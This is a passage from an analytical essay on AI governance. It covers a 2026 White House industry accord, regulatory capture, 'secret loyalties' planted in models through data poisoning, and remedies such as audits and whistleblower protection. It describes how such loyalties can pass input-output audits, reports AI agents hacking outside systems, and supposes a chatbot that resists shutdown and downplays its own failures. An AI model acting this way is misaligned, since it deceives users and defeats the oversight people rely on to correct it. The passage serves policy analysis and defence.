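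Compliance costs are a problem for smaller companies. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that audits are a fixed cost. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. A law could exempt small companies, but they would still face the cost when they grew large enough to challenge the leading companies.

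Whether a slowdown protects the leaders also depends on who has to slow down. Townhall says that Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If only the leading companies halved their pace, a competitor four months behind would catch up in eight months. If a law halved everyone's pace, the competitor would never catch up, and would need eight months instead of four to reach the leaders' present level. This assumes that the competitor can make progress without copying new work by the leaders. If so, the charge of protecting incumbents is stronger against a limit on everyone than against one that applies only at the frontier.

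Slowing AI development could even reduce the concentration of power. A company could gain an unassailable lead if its AI improved itself faster than competitors could follow. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement of this kind. Such limits would give researchers more time to find faults, and give rivals and governments more time to react to a company that was pulling ahead. Amodei has also worried that there could be too few "fingers on the button" if a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

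### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the signing as the moment when industry self-regulation became Washington's formal response to the summer's incidents. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight.

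The audits could catch some failures before they spread, but the companies have a lot of freedom. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complains that companies can define safety for themselves and face no stated consequences for breaking their promises. In the same article, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of generative AI, thinks the accord gives the public no voice and points out that it does not mention slowing down. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

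The companies that signed the accord gain the most from it, because they choose their own auditors and will meet regularly to set standards. A voluntary pledge imposes no requirements on newcomers, so it is less of a barrier to competition than licensing. That could change if Congress later made the signatories' standards law, which the accord leaves open.

The accord offers little protection against an operator who slants a chatbot. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies' commitment to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended". If a chatbot's owner made it quietly favour the owner's preferred candidate, it would be behaving as intended, so an auditor could approve it.

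80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. If such a committee answered only to the president, it could use discussions of a company's safety record to press the company to make its AI give political answers that favour him.

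### Secret loyalties

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues say a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular person's or group's interests and has not disclosed this. They classify such loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model can choose what to do. At one extreme, a model might insert one prepared line of code whenever it saw a certain phrase. At the other, a model that advised a competition regulator might look for any chance to help one company and decide for itself how to do it. The second kind would be much harder to find because there is no fixed phrase or action to search for.

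Someone who plants a secret loyalty wants the model to pass its tests, and a misaligned model with a hidden goal would also have reasons to pass them. Auditors can therefore look for both by examining a model's internal workings or its training data. A secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which helps auditors detect it. Testers could give a model the same proposed merger many times under different company names and check whether its advice changed. This test would be less useful against a goal that had emerged by accident and favoured no company.

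Kwon and colleagues report that secret loyalties created experimentally in open models can already go undetected in audits that examine only a model's inputs and outputs. They also mention a model in public use that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Grok 4, which looked up Musk's posts, fits this description. If nobody planted that behavior, as xAI's explanation implies, it was not a secret loyalty as Kwon and colleagues define the term.

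Others besides a model's owner could plant a hidden loyalty in it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists foreign governments, company employees and misaligned AI systems among those who might tamper with training data. If a misaligned system helped train its successor and made the successor secretly loyal to it, humans could lose control of AI through that loyalty.

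### How each danger could hide the other

Control over the main information channels would make it harder to respond to a rogue AI system. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If an AI company or a government friendly to it controlled those channels, far fewer people might learn of such a report, and politicians would be under less pressure to act. Weakening the independent press to prevent public panic about AI would therefore be a poor safety measure.

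A misaligned model could also distort the news even if nobody wanted it to. Suppose training had accidentally taught a popular chatbot to avoid being shut down. It might mislead users by playing down reports of its own failures. This example is hypothetical, but the *Hidden Persuaders* experiment suggests that a chatbot can sway its users without being told to.

### Measures that could lower both dangers

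Requiring developers to publish their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave, might help against both dangers. Testers could compare a model's behaviour with its specification, and a mismatch might reveal either misalignment or an undisclosed slant. The best evidence, xAI's publication of Grok's system prompts, suggests that openness works best against loyalties that a company is willing to write down.

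Better internal security would help against tampering. *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* recommends preventing anyone from making secret or unauthorised changes to a model, its training data or the systems that train it. xAI's account of the unauthorised edits to Grok and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents both show the need for this. Requiring two people to approve every important change would hinder a rogue employee or agent, but it would hinder an owner who could order both people to approve much less.

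The evidence for outside audits is stronger. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave the public a much fuller account of it, despite the limits OpenAI set. Auditors would also need to see more than a model's answers to find secret loyalties. The main difficulty is keeping auditors independent. Karpf expects that evaluators working in Anthropic's offices will either earn far less than the staff beside them and apply for jobs there, or depend on money from Anthropic's investors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it.

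Karpf notes that banks have supervisors inside them because governments require it and can impose large fines. A legal requirement would make it harder for an AI company to end its audits, but if officials also chose the auditors, they could use the audits to put political pressure on the company. A law could reduce both problems by requiring audits, funding them through a fee on all large developers, and having a body independent of ministers appoint the auditors. No AI company has yet worked under such a system, so its advantages are untested.

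80,000 Hours also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, because this makes it harder for insiders to conspire or for executives to suppress safety concerns. The internal documents about Grok's tiny safety team and the newspaper report about OpenAI's ignored warnings show that staff know things outsiders would struggle to discover, but not how many more employees would come forward if the law protected them. This protection would also become less useful as companies replaced staff with AI systems, because fewer people could object or talk to a journalist.
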